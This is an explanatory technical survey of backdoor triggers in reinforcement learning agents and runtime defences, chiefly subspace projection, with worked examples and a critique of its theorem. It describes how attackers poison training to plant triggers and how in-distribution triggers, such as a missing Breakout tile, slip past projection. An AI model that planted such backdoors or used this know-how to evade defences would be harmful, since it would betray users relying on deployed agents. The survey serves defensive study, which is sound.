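# Detecting and neutralizing backdoor triggers in reinforcement learning agents at run time

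## Backdoored agents and what can be observed while they run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers use it for games, robots, traffic signals and the control of radio networks. Training a good agent takes a lot of computing time, so many users get one that someone else has trained and may have planted a backdoor in. A backdoored agent does its job normally until a particular cue, the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then it acts as the attacker chose. Runtime defences try to detect or neutralize the trigger while the agent is running. Nearly all the evidence on these defences comes from small agents that play Atari games, cross grid worlds, wrestle in simulated contests or manage radio networks, and it is not yet known how much of it applies to larger systems.

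### Breakout, with and without a grey square

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of tiles. The player scores points by breaking tiles and loses a life by missing the ball. The *state* of the game is everything that determines what can happen next: the position and motion of the ball, the position of the paddle, and the remaining tiles. The *observation* is what the agent receives, in this case the image on the screen. At each step, the agent responds to an observation with an *action*, such as moving the paddle left, and receives a *reward* from the game. An *episode* is one full game.

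The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored immediately. The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Many training methods add a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the expected return from a state. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The critic is not used to play the game after training, and suppliers often do not ship it.

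An ordinary Breakout agent plays much as before when a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels appears in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing in the game happens. In *TrojDRL*, posted in 2019 and presented at the Design Automation Conference in 2020, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues trained agents that fail when the square appears. The attacker draws the patch onto a small share of the training observations and changes the rewards on those steps, so that ordinary training links the patch with the attacker's chosen action. In all five Atari games that Kiourti and colleagues tried, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to tie the patch to one chosen action. An untargeted version, which makes the agent act almost at random when the patch is visible, took between 80,000 and 320,000 altered states.

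Without the patch, the backdoored Breakout agent scored as well as a normally trained one, but with the patch it took the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time. It lost a life after 24 patched states on average, against 822 for a normal agent shown the same patch, and gained 1 point in that time, while the normal agent gained 250. In another game, Crazy Climber, the triggered agent failed after 423 states on average and the normal one after 664, but standard deviations near 480 make that gap unclear. The triggered agent scored nothing in that time, while the normal one scored 13,870, so counting only lost lives would have made the backdoor look weak.

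Kiourti and colleagues considered a strong attacker, who runs the training, and a weaker one, who can only tamper with what the training environment sends to the agent. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, a later paper, describes one backdoor that enters through a flawed software component and survives complete retraining, and another that an attacker adds to a finished policy without touching any training data. A clean training log is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no backdoor, which is one reason to monitor the agent while it runs.

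### What a trigger can look like

The corner patch is the easiest trigger to reason about. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for learned controllers in mobile radio networks, writes it as a disturbance added to the true state:

s†ₜ = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ)

Here s†ₜ is what the agent perceives at step t, sₜ is the true state, and f is the attacker's trigger function, which may depend on everything observed so far. The policy acts on s†ₜ, but the environment transitions from sₜ. In Breakout, the trigger changes the image the agent sees but not how the ball moves. If a defence could subtract f, the agent would be playing the normal game again.

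An in-distribution trigger is harder to subtract because it consists of elements that belong to the environment. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) define it as a set of conditions that almost never arises naturally but that an attacker can create on purpose. Their Breakout trigger is a single missing tile, in an arrangement that looks like ordinary play but that the game's mechanics would not produce in practice. They also built a trigger for a grid world where the agent must get past a wall of lava to reach a goal. When extra lava squares form a cross with the wall, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Over 1,000 episodes without the cross, the backdoored agent and a benign one both succeeded about 95% of the time, so performance tests alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

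Triggers can also stretch over time. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) distinguish instant triggers, which are complete in a single observation, from sequential ones. In one of their test attacks, a patch appears in each corner of the screen in clockwise order over four consecutive steps, and the harmful actions start only after the fourth. A filter that checks each frame separately would have to flag a patch in one corner, since no frame contains the whole pattern.

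When agents compete, the attacker may not need to alter the observation. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used an opponent's action as the trigger in simulated contests where humanoid and ant-like bodies race, block or wrestle each other. The action was standing still, which is unusual enough in these contests to serve as a signal but inconspicuous enough for a human viewer to miss. The victim's win rate fell by 17% to 37%, while its loss rate rose by only 4% to 33% because some of the lost wins became ties. An opponent trigger changes the true state, so the equation above does not apply, and a defence that erased the motionless opponent from the observation would also erase something the agent needs to see in order to play. Searching for such a trigger in advance is also laborious because, as *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a defence for two-player contests, points out, the trigger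 is a sequence of continuous actions of unknown length.

Any of these triggers can also activate a hard-coded backdoor, in which the attacker leaves the normal policy unchanged and adds a separate harmful one with an if-then rule. Wang and colleagues used such an agent only as a model for their learned backdoor to imitate. They thought it useless in practice, because a user who reads the code would notice the explicit branch and the variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, disagree because a user who receives a sealed agent cannot read the code. Which view applies depends on the user's access to the code. Whether the backdoor is hard-coded or learned also affects the choice of defence, because several methods depend on the backdoor being in the learned network. When Guo and Huang hard-coded the attacks, PolicyCleanse and three methods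 adapted from image classification dropped to an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered case scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

### What the defender has to work with

Most of the literature assumes a defender who has a finished policy trained by someone else and lacks the resources to retrain it. The defender does not know what the trigger is, what it makes the agent do, or whether there is one. However, they can run the agent in a clean environment, a version of the task in which no trigger appears, and record what is normal. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this position and projects each observation onto a safe subspace, meaning the directions along which clean observations vary most. The amount of clean data required varies widely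 between defences. ORAN-DEFEND uses 2,048 clean states by default, while PolicyGuard fits its model of normal behaviour on 20,000 episodes.

The papers differ on whether the defender can inspect the agent's network. Vyas and colleagues assume the defender has its architecture and weights, while Guo and Huang and *ORAN-DEFEND* assume only black-box access. A defense that relies on the architecture and weights doesn't help a user whose supplier won't share them.

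Defenders usually trust the clean environment more than they should. The weaker attacker in TrojDRL tampers with the simulator in which the agent trains. A defender who records clean data in that same simulator could record the trigger as normal, and a detector calibrated on those recordings would then fail to flag it. It is safer to get the test environment from a source that the agent's supplier could not access.

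### Three questions, and a separate choice

Detecting a backdoor can mean determining whether a policy is backdoored, whether an episode is triggered, or whether a single step is triggered. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others. For example, a backdoored policy may run clean episodes for months if the attacker does not present the trigger.

PolicyCleanse tests the policy by training an opponent on the reverse of the suspect agent's reward, to find out whether some behaviour makes the suspect's performance collapse. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) similarly searches for a sequence of opponent actions that leads to low returns, using as few simulated runs as possible. Both searches can run without an attacker present, but they need a simulator and time, and most of that work should be done before deployment.

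*PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in agents trained under safety constraints, defines an episode as triggered if at least one of its states contains the trigger, even if that is one state in a thousand. The detector of Vyas and colleagues classifies whole episodes, while PolicyGuard classifies each step by scoring it against a model of normal trajectories.

Some papers conflate detecting trigger activations with detecting backdoored policies. Yu and colleagues introduce their detection experiment as a test of whether BehaviorGuard identifies trigger activations, but they interpret the result as separation between clean and backdoored policies. The two would coincide only if the backdoor left the same trace whether or not the trigger was present. That may be partly true, since their method relies on shifts in action probabilities that they report even on clean inputs, but it needs its own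 evidence.

Even step-level labels can be ambiguous. The agents of Wang and colleagues have a memory, so the opponent can trigger the backdoor by standing still briefly, then resume normal play, and the victim will fail some steps later. Those later steps contain no trigger, but the backdoor is still driving the victim's actions. Whether an alarm during them counts as correct depends on how the experimenter labeled them.

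A defender can use detection or sanitization. Detection produces a score or an alarm but doesn't change what the agent does, so someone has to decide how to respond, for example by handing a car back to its driver. Sanitization alters the observation so that the trigger no longer reaches the policy. The filter runs on every step, so it doesn't need to decide whether a trigger is present, but any distortion it causes also affects clean steps. Other methods leave the observation unchanged and replace the agent's action. Plan2Cleanse treats this as a separate problem, in which the defender chooses actions during deployment to maximize the expected return without changing the policy's parameters.

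### Why defences for image classifiers do not simply carry over

Backdoors and the defences against them appeared first in image classifiers. Kiourti and colleagues tried some of these defences on their agents. Activation clustering, which groups training examples by the network's internal response to them, found no separate cluster for the poisoned states, because they made up only 0.025% of the data, too little to form one. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that drives a network towards one output, recovered something close to the grey square when the attack was targeted. Against the untargeted attack on Breakout, it returned four different patterns, one for each action, and none was the real trigger.

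Backdoors are hard to detect from an agent's actions because a state often has no single correct action. An image of a stop sign has one right label, and a classifier that outputs another is wrong. In Breakout, when the ball is high among the tiles, moving left, moving right and waiting may all be fine, so a strange action is poor evidence of a backdoor. In Crazy Climber, Kiourti and colleagues found that the untargeted agent's actions under the trigger did not concentrate on one choice, and that it was difficult to distinguish them from its actions without the trigger unless its usual mix of actions was known. Almost every runtime method therefore starts by recording clean behaviour.

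Harm also builds up over steps. In Breakout, roughly 20 states pass between paddle hits, so the 24 states to a lost life amount to about one missed return. A single wrong move early in the ball's flight does little harm because the paddle can still get back, which gives a defence perhaps a dozen steps in which an alarm is still useful. In the lava world, the agent cannot recover from even one step into the lava. And because the agent's actions determine what it observes next, a few bad moves can carry it into positions that clean data hardly cover. Later observations may then look abnormal even after the trigger has gone, which can make the problem easier to detect but its starting point harder to identify.

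Finally, a defence meant to prevent harm cannot wait until the episode ends. Guo and Huang note that SHINE, a 2024 method by Yuan and colleagues, needs a complete episode before it can identify the triggered steps. That is useful for investigating afterwards. The contests of Wang and colleagues mostly lasted 60 to 70 steps, and such a method could start its analysis only after the match was over.

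### What each kind of defence must see

In practice, the choice of method depends first on what the defender can access, and only then on accuracy. If the agent runs behind a remote interface, the defender may see only its chosen actions. A defender who has the agent's weights can also read its activations, the numbers that its internal neurons produce for each observation, and usually its action probabilities. The critic is the least likely to be available. According to Guo and Huang, BIRD (Chen et al., 2023) depends on it.

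| What the defence must see | Example | What it delivers | Access that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Subspace projection, Bharti and colleagues | A sanitized observation at every step | A point between sensor and policy where the defender can change the input |
| Action probabilities | BehaviorGuard, Yu and colleagues | A verdict on the policy from a whole run, and corrected actions during it | The full probabilities, where the agent returns only its choice |
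| Actions only, paired with observations | PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang | A score for each step | Little, beyond many clean episodes |
| Activations | Quantile detector, Vyas and colleagues | A verdict on each episode | The network's weights and architecture |
| Critic | BIRD | A search for the trigger, then fine-tuning of the policy | The critic itself, and the means to retrain |

"Actions only" means that the defence sees the action the agent took but not the action probabilities. PolicyGuard still needs the observation the agent was responding to. The table includes BIRD because it shows how a critic can be used, but a defender who cannot retrain the agent cannot use BIRD because it requires fine-tuning.

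## Projecting observations onto a subspace learned from clean data

A defender who can change what the agent sees, but cannot inspect or retrain the agent, can use subspace projection. The method learns from clean data how observations normally vary, then removes all other variation from each new observation before the policy receives it. Bharti and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS in 2022, with a proof that it limits the damage from one class of triggers, all of which alter observations. They knew of no earlier defence for backdoored policies that came with a proof. *Plan2Cleanse* compares several defences and does not list opponent triggers among the attacks that projection addresses.

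### The procedure

An observation is a list of D numbers, or a point in D-dimensional space. In the version of Breakout that Bharti and colleagues used, the agent receives the last four screen images, each scaled down to 84 by 84 pixels, so D = 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224. The pixels of a tile all change together when the ball breaks it, and the border pixels never change, so clean observations vary a lot in some directions of this space and hardly or not at all in others.

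The defender prepares the projection once, before deployment:

1. Run the agent in a clean environment and record n observations, s₁ to sₙ.
2. Average them to get the mean observation m, and subtract m from each of them. This is centring.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, a D by D table whose entry in row a and column b measures how strongly the a-th and b-th numbers of the observation vary together.
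4. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix, u₁ to u_D. These are D directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue, λ₁ to λ_D, equal to the variance of the clean data along that direction. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
5. Keep the first d eigenvectors. The safe subspace consists of all combinations of these d directions.

While the agent runs, a wrapper around it replaces every observation s with

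ŝ = m + (u₁·(s − m)) u₁ + … + (u_d·(s − m)) u_d

Each dot product measures how far the centred observation extends along one of the kept directions. The sum rebuilds the observation from those d measurements alone, and the unchanged policy chooses its action from the result, ŝ. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations but is done only once, and each projection takes on the order of D². Bharti and colleagues point out that the method is a linear special case of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it.

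Their own algorithm has no centring step because, to keep the analysis simple, they assume that clean observations average zero. They say the results extend directly to observations with a nonzero mean, and *ORAN-DEFEND* includes explicit steps for subtracting the mean and adding it back. Applying their uncentred algorithm to raw data can produce the wrong subspace, as the following example shows.

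### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a machine has three sensors whose clean readings average zero, with variances 4, 1 and 0.01. The readings vary independently, so the eigenvectors are the three sensor axes and the eigenvalues are the three variances. With d = 2, the first two axes span the safe subspace, and the projection keeps the first two readings and sets the third to its mean of zero.

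At some step the true readings are (1.5, −0.8, 0.1), and the attacker adds the trigger (0, 0, 3). The observation becomes

(1.5, −0.8, 0.1) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.5, −0.8, 3.1)

and the projection turns it into (1.5, −0.8, 0). The trigger is gone, and so is the 0.1 that the third sensor really measured. If the attacker had done nothing, the projection would have turned (1.5, −0.8, 0.1) into (1.5, −0.8, 0) as well. The policy therefore receives the same input with and without the attack, and it never sees the clean detail in either case.

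That detail accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 5.01, or 0.2%, but it may still be important. Variance measures how much a reading changes, not how much the policy needs it. For example, a vibration sensor's reading may hardly change until a bearing starts to fail. The length of the part that the projection removes is called the residual. It is 3.1 with the trigger and 0.1 without it, so the same calculation can also be used to raise an alarm.

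If the third sensor averages 7 instead of zero and the defender skips the centring, the average square of its reading is 49.01, which makes it look like the strongest direction. With d = 2, the method then keeps the third and first sensors and discards the second, so the trigger passes through unchanged. With centring, projection returns the third sensor's reading to 7, whether it was 7.1 in clean operation or 10.1 under attack.

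A real defender has to estimate the true directions from a finite sample, so the estimated subspace will be slightly tilted. If the second kept direction leans 5 degrees towards the third sensor, a trigger of 3 leaves 3 × sin 5°, or about 0.26, after projection, nearly all of it as a false change in the second sensor. This remainder is proportional to the size of the trigger, so a trigger of 30 would leave 2.6. A guarantee for an estimated subspace therefore needs some limit on how large the attacker can make the triggered observation.

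### Choosing how many directions to keep

In the example, d = 1 would lose the second sensor, while d = 3 would remove nothing. Bharti and colleagues saw both effects in Atari games, where the sanitized agent's score dropped when d was too small or too large.

Their theory assumes that the defender knows the right subspace dimension, d. In practice, they plotted the eigenvalues of the clean covariance matrix on a logarithmic scale and kept the eigenvectors before the first big drop. They also describe the rule as keeping every eigenvector with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. They ended up with d = 24 out of 32 dimensions in one game and about 20,000 out of 28,224 in Breakout.

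Measuring the drop on a logarithmic scale can change d. *ORAN-DEFEND* instead defines d as the position of the largest absolute drop between neighbouring singular values of the centred data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the three-sensor example, the singular values are proportional to 2, 1 and 0.1. The largest absolute drop is from 2 to 1, so this rule would give d = 1 and discard a useful sensor. On a logarithmic scale, the largest drop is from 1 to 0.1, which gives d = 2. The exact choice of d made little difference in *ORAN-DEFEND*'s own experiments, which used d = 20 out of 160 dimensions, because the sanitized agent's return against triggers outside the subspace was stable for any d from about 10 upwards.

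A threshold as low as 10⁻¹⁰ keeps nearly every direction in which clean observations vary at all. The safe subspace then takes up 75% of the dimensions in the smaller game and 71% in Breakout. This helps clean performance, since the projection removes almost nothing from normal observations. It also leaves an attacker many directions to use, because a trigger inside the safe subspace passes through.

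### What the theorem assumes and promises

The theorem of Bharti and colleagues applies to a task with continuous observations, a finite set of actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, the return can then be at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes the following:

- Without a trigger, the backdoored policy is optimal. It may do anything on observations that clean operation never produces.
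- Clean observations stay within some fixed distance of zero in the discarded directions, and they are sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve. A constant K measures how close they come to that limit.
- The policy is Lipschitz: if two observations are a distance x apart, the policy's action probabilities for them differ by at most L·x in total.
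- The trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. It can otherwise take any form, and it can depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far.
- The expected length of the triggered observation is at most B at every step. The attacker can sometimes use a huge trigger, provided that the average stays within the limit.
- The last eigenvalue that the defender keeps is strictly larger than the first one discarded. The difference, g = λ_d − λ_(d+1), is the eigengap.

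Let V* be the best possible expected return in the clean environment, and let V be the expected return of the sanitized agent under attack. For any ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of clean samples,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D) + ε

provided that the number of independent clean samples satisfies

n ≥ C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · λ₁² · (D + log(2/p)) / (g² · (1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

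where C is a fixed constant. The square-root term is the approximation error, the price of throwing away clean detail. It stays the same however much clean data the defender collects, and disappears only if clean observations do not vary at all in the discarded directions. The ε is the estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The original theorem therefore includes the square of the eigengap g. This is easy to miss because Bharti and colleagues give the sample count in their abstract as O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), which leaves out g, d, B, L, K and λ₁. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) restates the result with g² in the denominator but still omits the factor d.

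### Where the bound comes from

The proof splits the lost return into three parts by imagining an intermediate defender who knows the true safe subspace.

When nobody is attacking, this ideal defender's only loss comes from the clean detail that the projection removes. Because the policy is Lipschitz with constant L, removing a piece of length x changes the action probabilities by at most L·x. The average length of the removed piece is at most the square root of the discarded variance.

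The proof then has to relate altered actions to lost return. Immediate reward can be misleading here, as a small example by Bharti and colleagues shows. An agent normally goes left, earning nothing on that step and 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. A single false observation makes it go right instead, which earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, even if the attacker never interferes again. The attack raises the immediate reward by 1 but lowers the total by 98.

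In the worst case, one wrong action loses the whole future return, up to 1/(1 − γ). The agent can make such a mistake at any step, and an episode counts for 1/(1 − γ) steps after discounting, so the bound contains the product, 1/(1 − γ)². The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies as a discounted sum of the losses from their differing choices. For the clean comparison, the lemma requires only the states that the original policy visits, so the proof doesn't have to account for unfamiliar states that a slightly altered policy might reach.

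With the ideal defender, an attack does not change the agent's actions. Projection is linear, so projecting a triggered observation gives the projected true observation plus the projected trigger, and the projected trigger is zero because the trigger lies in the discarded directions.

The rest of the loss comes from using the estimated subspace instead of the true one. A triggered observation's projections onto the two subspaces differ by at most the observation's length times the distance between the projection operators. The average length is at most B, so the accumulated loss is at most B·L/(1 − γ)² times that distance.

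The proof bounds that distance using a result from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, which limits how far estimated eigenvectors can stray from the true ones when there is a gap between the true eigenvalues (the eigengap). *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens this gap to signal strength and the error in the covariance matrix to noise. If the clean variances along two directions are 1.00 and 0.99, a modest sample can easily rank them in the wrong order, and a defender who wants to keep only one direction may keep the wrong one. This is very unlikely if the variances are 1 and 0.01.

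Such a mix-up hardly affects clean performance, because the defender loses about the same variance either way. *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (2016) studies this loss for principal component analysis, which projects data onto its leading eigenvectors. It uses other techniques to handle arbitrarily small gaps, because results about the subspace itself get worse as the gap shrinks. But the mix-up can defeat the defense, because a trigger along the direction that the defender meant to discard will now get through. The gap therefore matters far more for blocking the trigger than for maintaining clean performance.

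With the bound from Yu, Wang and Samworth, the distance between the projections is at most a constant times K²·λ₁·√d/g·√((D + log(2/p))/n). Setting the resulting loss equal to ε and solving for n squares every factor, which is why the sample count contains (1 − γ)⁴ and g².

### How many samples the formula gives

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 10⁸. For Breakout, D = 28,224. If ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return, the short formula from the abstract gives 2.8 × 10¹² samples, ignoring constant factors. The experiments used about 33,000 samples, roughly 86 million times fewer.

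Allowing a larger error doesn't reduce the required number of samples enough. The return on this task can never exceed 100, so the theorem is uninformative at ε = 100, yet the formula still requires 2.8 × 10⁸ samples. With 32,768 samples, it gives an ε of about 9,300. More generally, when n is about as large as D, the short formula gives an error of about 1/(1 − γ)², while the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the result is uninformative for any discount factor that people use in practice.

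The omitted factors increase the requirement further. The factor d alone raises it for Breakout from 2.8 × 10¹² to about 5.6 × 10¹⁶. The ratio λ₁/g is at least 1 and can be very large if the defender keeps directions with very small eigenvalues. If λ₁ were 1 and the gap g were 10⁻¹⁰, the squared ratio would contribute another factor of 10²⁰. A very smooth policy, with a small L, would lower the requirement, but a working backdoor prevents L from being very small. If a trigger makes the policy switch from choosing one action with certainty to choosing another with certainty, the action probabilities change by 2 in total, so L times the length of the trigger must be at least 2. For a trigger that is present at every step, L·B is therefore about 2 or more.

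The dependence on D is probably too pessimistic. *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators* (2014) bounds the error in an estimated covariance matrix by its effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. In the three-sensor example, this is 5.01/4, or about 1.25, instead of 3. According to *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017), the effective rank can be far below D when the eigenvalues fall off quickly, as they plausibly do for game screens. But it is never less than 1, so even the best case still requires 10⁸ samples at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, before the other factors are included.

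A smaller technical problem is that the proof keeps only the part of the covariance error that dominates when n is much larger than D. In the Breakout experiments, n was at most 1.3 times D, and in most runs it was smaller than D.

The approximation error can be large too. In the three-sensor example, a trigger of length 3 that flips the action with certainty requires L to be at least 2/3. The discarded standard deviation is 0.1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound on lost return is at least 2/3 × 10⁴ × 0.1, or about 667, even for a defender who knows the subspace perfectly. The most that can be lost is 100. The 10⁻¹⁰ threshold seems to give a smaller error. In Breakout it discards about 8,200 directions, each with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, and if those measured variances are accurate, the bound is at most 9·L. This bound could be meaningful only if L is small, and L is hard to determine for a trained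 network.

The theorem shows that projection works in principle against every trigger in its class, including triggers that adapt to the agent's behaviour, even if the defender knows nothing about the trigger. However, it cannot certify a particular deployment. It also shows that the problem is harder when the horizon is long, the eigengap is small, the policy reacts sharply to small changes, or the discarded directions contain clean information.

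The most useful part of the proof for a defender may be the step showing that projection removes the trigger, because it also holds for an estimated subspace. If the trigger is exactly orthogonal to the directions the defender kept, the sanitized agent performs exactly as well under attack as it does without one. This result requires no Lipschitz constant, discount factor or minimum number of samples. The defender can measure that performance by running the sanitized agent in the clean environment, which replaces the loose bound on approximation error with an actual score. The step also holds for policies that were never optimal, because it compares the same agent with and without the attack.

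The user cannot verify whether the attacker's trigger is at right angles to the kept directions. The attacker chooses the trigger, and can do so after reading about the defence.

### The experiments on Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. They acted as the attacker, altering observations and rewards to train one type of backdoor into each game's agent. In Boxing, the agent reads the game's memory instead of the screen.

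| | Boxing-RAM | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8 bytes of memory at each of the last 4 time steps | The last 4 screen images, 84 by 84 pixels each |
| Dimensions, D | 32 | 28,224 |
| Available actions | 18 | 3 |
| Trigger | An unused byte, normally 0, changes to 255 | A square of 6 by 6 pixels at the top left |
| Behaviour under the trigger | Moves close to the opponent and does not fight back | Stands still |
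| Clean samples, n | 1 to 24 | 2,048 to 36,864 |
| Directions kept, d | 24 | About 20,000 |

In both Boxing and Breakout, the backdoored agent scored well in the clean environment and badly when the trigger was present. With few clean samples, the sanitized agent also did badly. Its score rose as the number of samples, n, increased, and with enough samples it matched the original agent's score in the clean environment, even with the trigger active. Bharti and colleagues published the scores only as curves, so the exact degree of recovery isn't available. Each point averages 20 episodes, from four trials of five episodes each.

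The curves don't include a sanitized agent in the clean environment, so they don't show how much the filter lowers the score when there is no attack. The triggered score is a good substitute, though. If the projection removes the trigger completely, the policy receives the same inputs in both environments, so an agent that plays at full strength with the trigger present must also do so without it.

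Collecting independent samples requires many games. Bharti and colleagues took one observation from each clean episode, so 32,768 samples required 32,768 games of Breakout. They report that about twice as many correlated samples worked as well in the games they tested, so some 65,000 observations from ordinary continuous play would be enough. That is less than 0.1% of the 80 million states on which Kiourti and colleagues trained their Atari agents.

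The choice of trigger explains much of why 33,000 samples were enough in Boxing, when the formula could not guarantee success even with a billion. The trigger sits in an unused byte that is zero in every clean observation, so every direction the defender can learn from clean data has a zero in that position. The projection therefore erases the trigger even when the defender has only one clean sample. With n = 1 the agent still plays badly, because keeping a single direction discards nearly all the information about the fight. Additional samples help only by letting the projection keep more of that information, since the trigger is already gone.

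The sample counts support this reading. Without centring, n samples span at most n directions, so a defender needs at least as many samples as directions. Bharti and colleagues eventually kept 24 directions for Boxing and 20,000 for Breakout, and their largest samples, 24 and 36,864 observations, meet this minimum. Their smallest Breakout sample, 2,048 observations, could preserve at most about a tenth of the directions they kept. The same argument about the trigger applies to Breakout if the pixels under the square never change in clean play, which is plausible for a patch in the top left corner but would need checking on the recorded frames.

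The theorem doesn't use any of this. It allows for estimation errors that let part of the trigger through, and for a great deal of leakage when the eigengap is tiny. But when clean data never vary in the direction of the trigger, nothing leaks. The formula therefore overstates leakage most in the situation where projection works best. The experiments tested only such situations, or ones close to them, so they are weak evidence about a trigger in a direction where clean observations vary slightly.

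*ORAN-DEFEND* reports even smaller requirements in radio-network control, with full recovery at n = 8. Its observations have 160 dimensions, and the experimenters constructed the triggers for this test to lie outside the safe subspace. The agent also has only two actions, one of which is always harmful, so it can still choose correctly when the filter blurs the observation. It isn't entirely clear whether n counts clean states or clean episodes, because the paper uses both definitions in different places. Eight states could span at most seven directions after centring, well short of the d = 20 the test was supposed to use.

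Vyas and colleagues evaluated the projection on Breakout again, with 32,768 clean samples. Keeping 20,000 dimensions preserved the agent's play and neutralized the white square, which they describe as 3 by 3 pixels. The sanitized agent scored higher under attack than the original agent did in the clean environment. The method should not improve play, so the difference is most likely due to chance variation between games. The projection did not neutralize their own trigger, the missing tile.

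## When projection fails and what it costs

Whoever trained the agent can record clean observations, compute nearly the same subspace that the defender will, and place the trigger inside it, where the theorem of Bharti and colleagues offers no protection.

### A missing tile in Breakout

Vyas and colleagues tested projection against their missing-tile trigger, a gap in the wall that normal play would not produce. They planted the backdoor as the strong attacker of Kiourti and colleagues would. They then ran projection against this trigger and a plain corner patch, first increasing the number of clean samples, then keeping it at 32,768 while increasing the number of directions kept.

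When the trigger was a missing tile, projection did not raise the score at any sample size, and the number of directions made little difference. In sanitized screens from the two tests, the patch is gone but the gap in the wall remains.

Vyas and colleagues saw a minor improvement above 25,000 directions, probably because the agent got a slightly sharper picture of the game, or by chance. The filter can't have begun to remove the trigger, because every extra direction lets more of the observation through, and with all 28,224 directions the filter does nothing.

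The gap survives projection because tiles often disappear in clean play. For example, a wall might have two tiles, where the ball can reach the back tile only after breaking the front one. A pair of numbers can represent the wall, front tile first, with 1 for a missing tile and 0 for a present one. Clean play produces (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but never (0, 1). Both numbers vary in the clean data, so a defender who keeps both directions keeps the whole plane. That plane includes the impossible state (0, 1), so projection returns it unchanged.

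Keeping fewer directions doesn't solve the problem. If the three clean states are equally common, their mean is (0.67, 0.33), and in the strongest direction both tiles vanish together. With only that direction kept, projection turns both the impossible state and the ordinary state (1, 0) into (0.67, 0.33). This removes the trigger, but the agent can no longer tell which tile is missing. In the real game, a filter coarse enough to erase the gap would probably also erase details the agent needs to play.

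Projection onto the safe subspace removes unfamiliar directions from a state, so an anomalous state made entirely of familiar directions passes through. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a plain-language account of this experiment from Bentham's Gaze, describes the subspace as a way to remove anomalous states, which is slightly wrong.

Bharti and colleagues state the restriction on triggers as a formal assumption and name it in their conclusion as a limitation to address, although Vyas and colleagues call it implicit and question whether the guarantee holds for realistic attacks. The missing tile therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows how easily an attacker can use a trigger the theorem doesn't cover. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) builds backdoored agents for four environments and concentrates on in-distribution triggers, on the grounds that they are the more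 serious security threat. *TooBadRL* (2025), a paper on attacks, reports that projection reduced its attack score by less than 6% in each of four simulated control tasks when the trigger altered the features that most influence the agent.

### How much of a trigger projection removes

Many triggers lie partly inside the safe subspace and partly outside it. *ORAN-DEFEND* measures this with the share of the trigger's length that lies outside:

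share outside = (length of the part of the trigger outside the safe subspace) / (length of the whole trigger)

In the earlier example with three sensors, the safe subspace consisted of the first two. The trigger (2, 0, 0) lies entirely inside it, so the share of its length outside the subspace is 0/2 = 0 and projection removes nothing. The trigger (2, 0, 2) has an outside part of (0, 0, 2), which has length 2. The whole trigger has length √8, or about 2.83, so the share is about 0.71.

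A share as high as 0.71 doesn't guarantee that the defence worked. Projection turns (2, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 0), the same disturbance it leaves from the first trigger. If a disturbance of 2 on the first sensor is enough to activate the backdoor, projection has not prevented the attack. The policy responds to what remains after projection, and the defender can infer little about that response from the share without also knowing the trigger's size and how strongly the policy reacts to it.

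*ORAN-DEFEND* calls this ratio of lengths an energy fraction, but energy normally refers to squared length, which would give 0.5 for the second trigger instead of 0.71. Using lengths makes the removed part look larger in the paper's results. By Pythagoras' theorem, the fraction of the trigger's length that survives is √(1 − share²), which is also 0.71 for the second trigger.

### Radio-network telemetry

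*ORAN-DEFEND* applies projection to agents that help run a mobile radio network. Network operators can buy these agents from outside vendors, often as sealed programs. At each step the agent receives eight measurements, including download and upload speeds, error rates and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. It chooses between an action that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it. The defender keeps 20 directions, estimated from 2,048 clean states.

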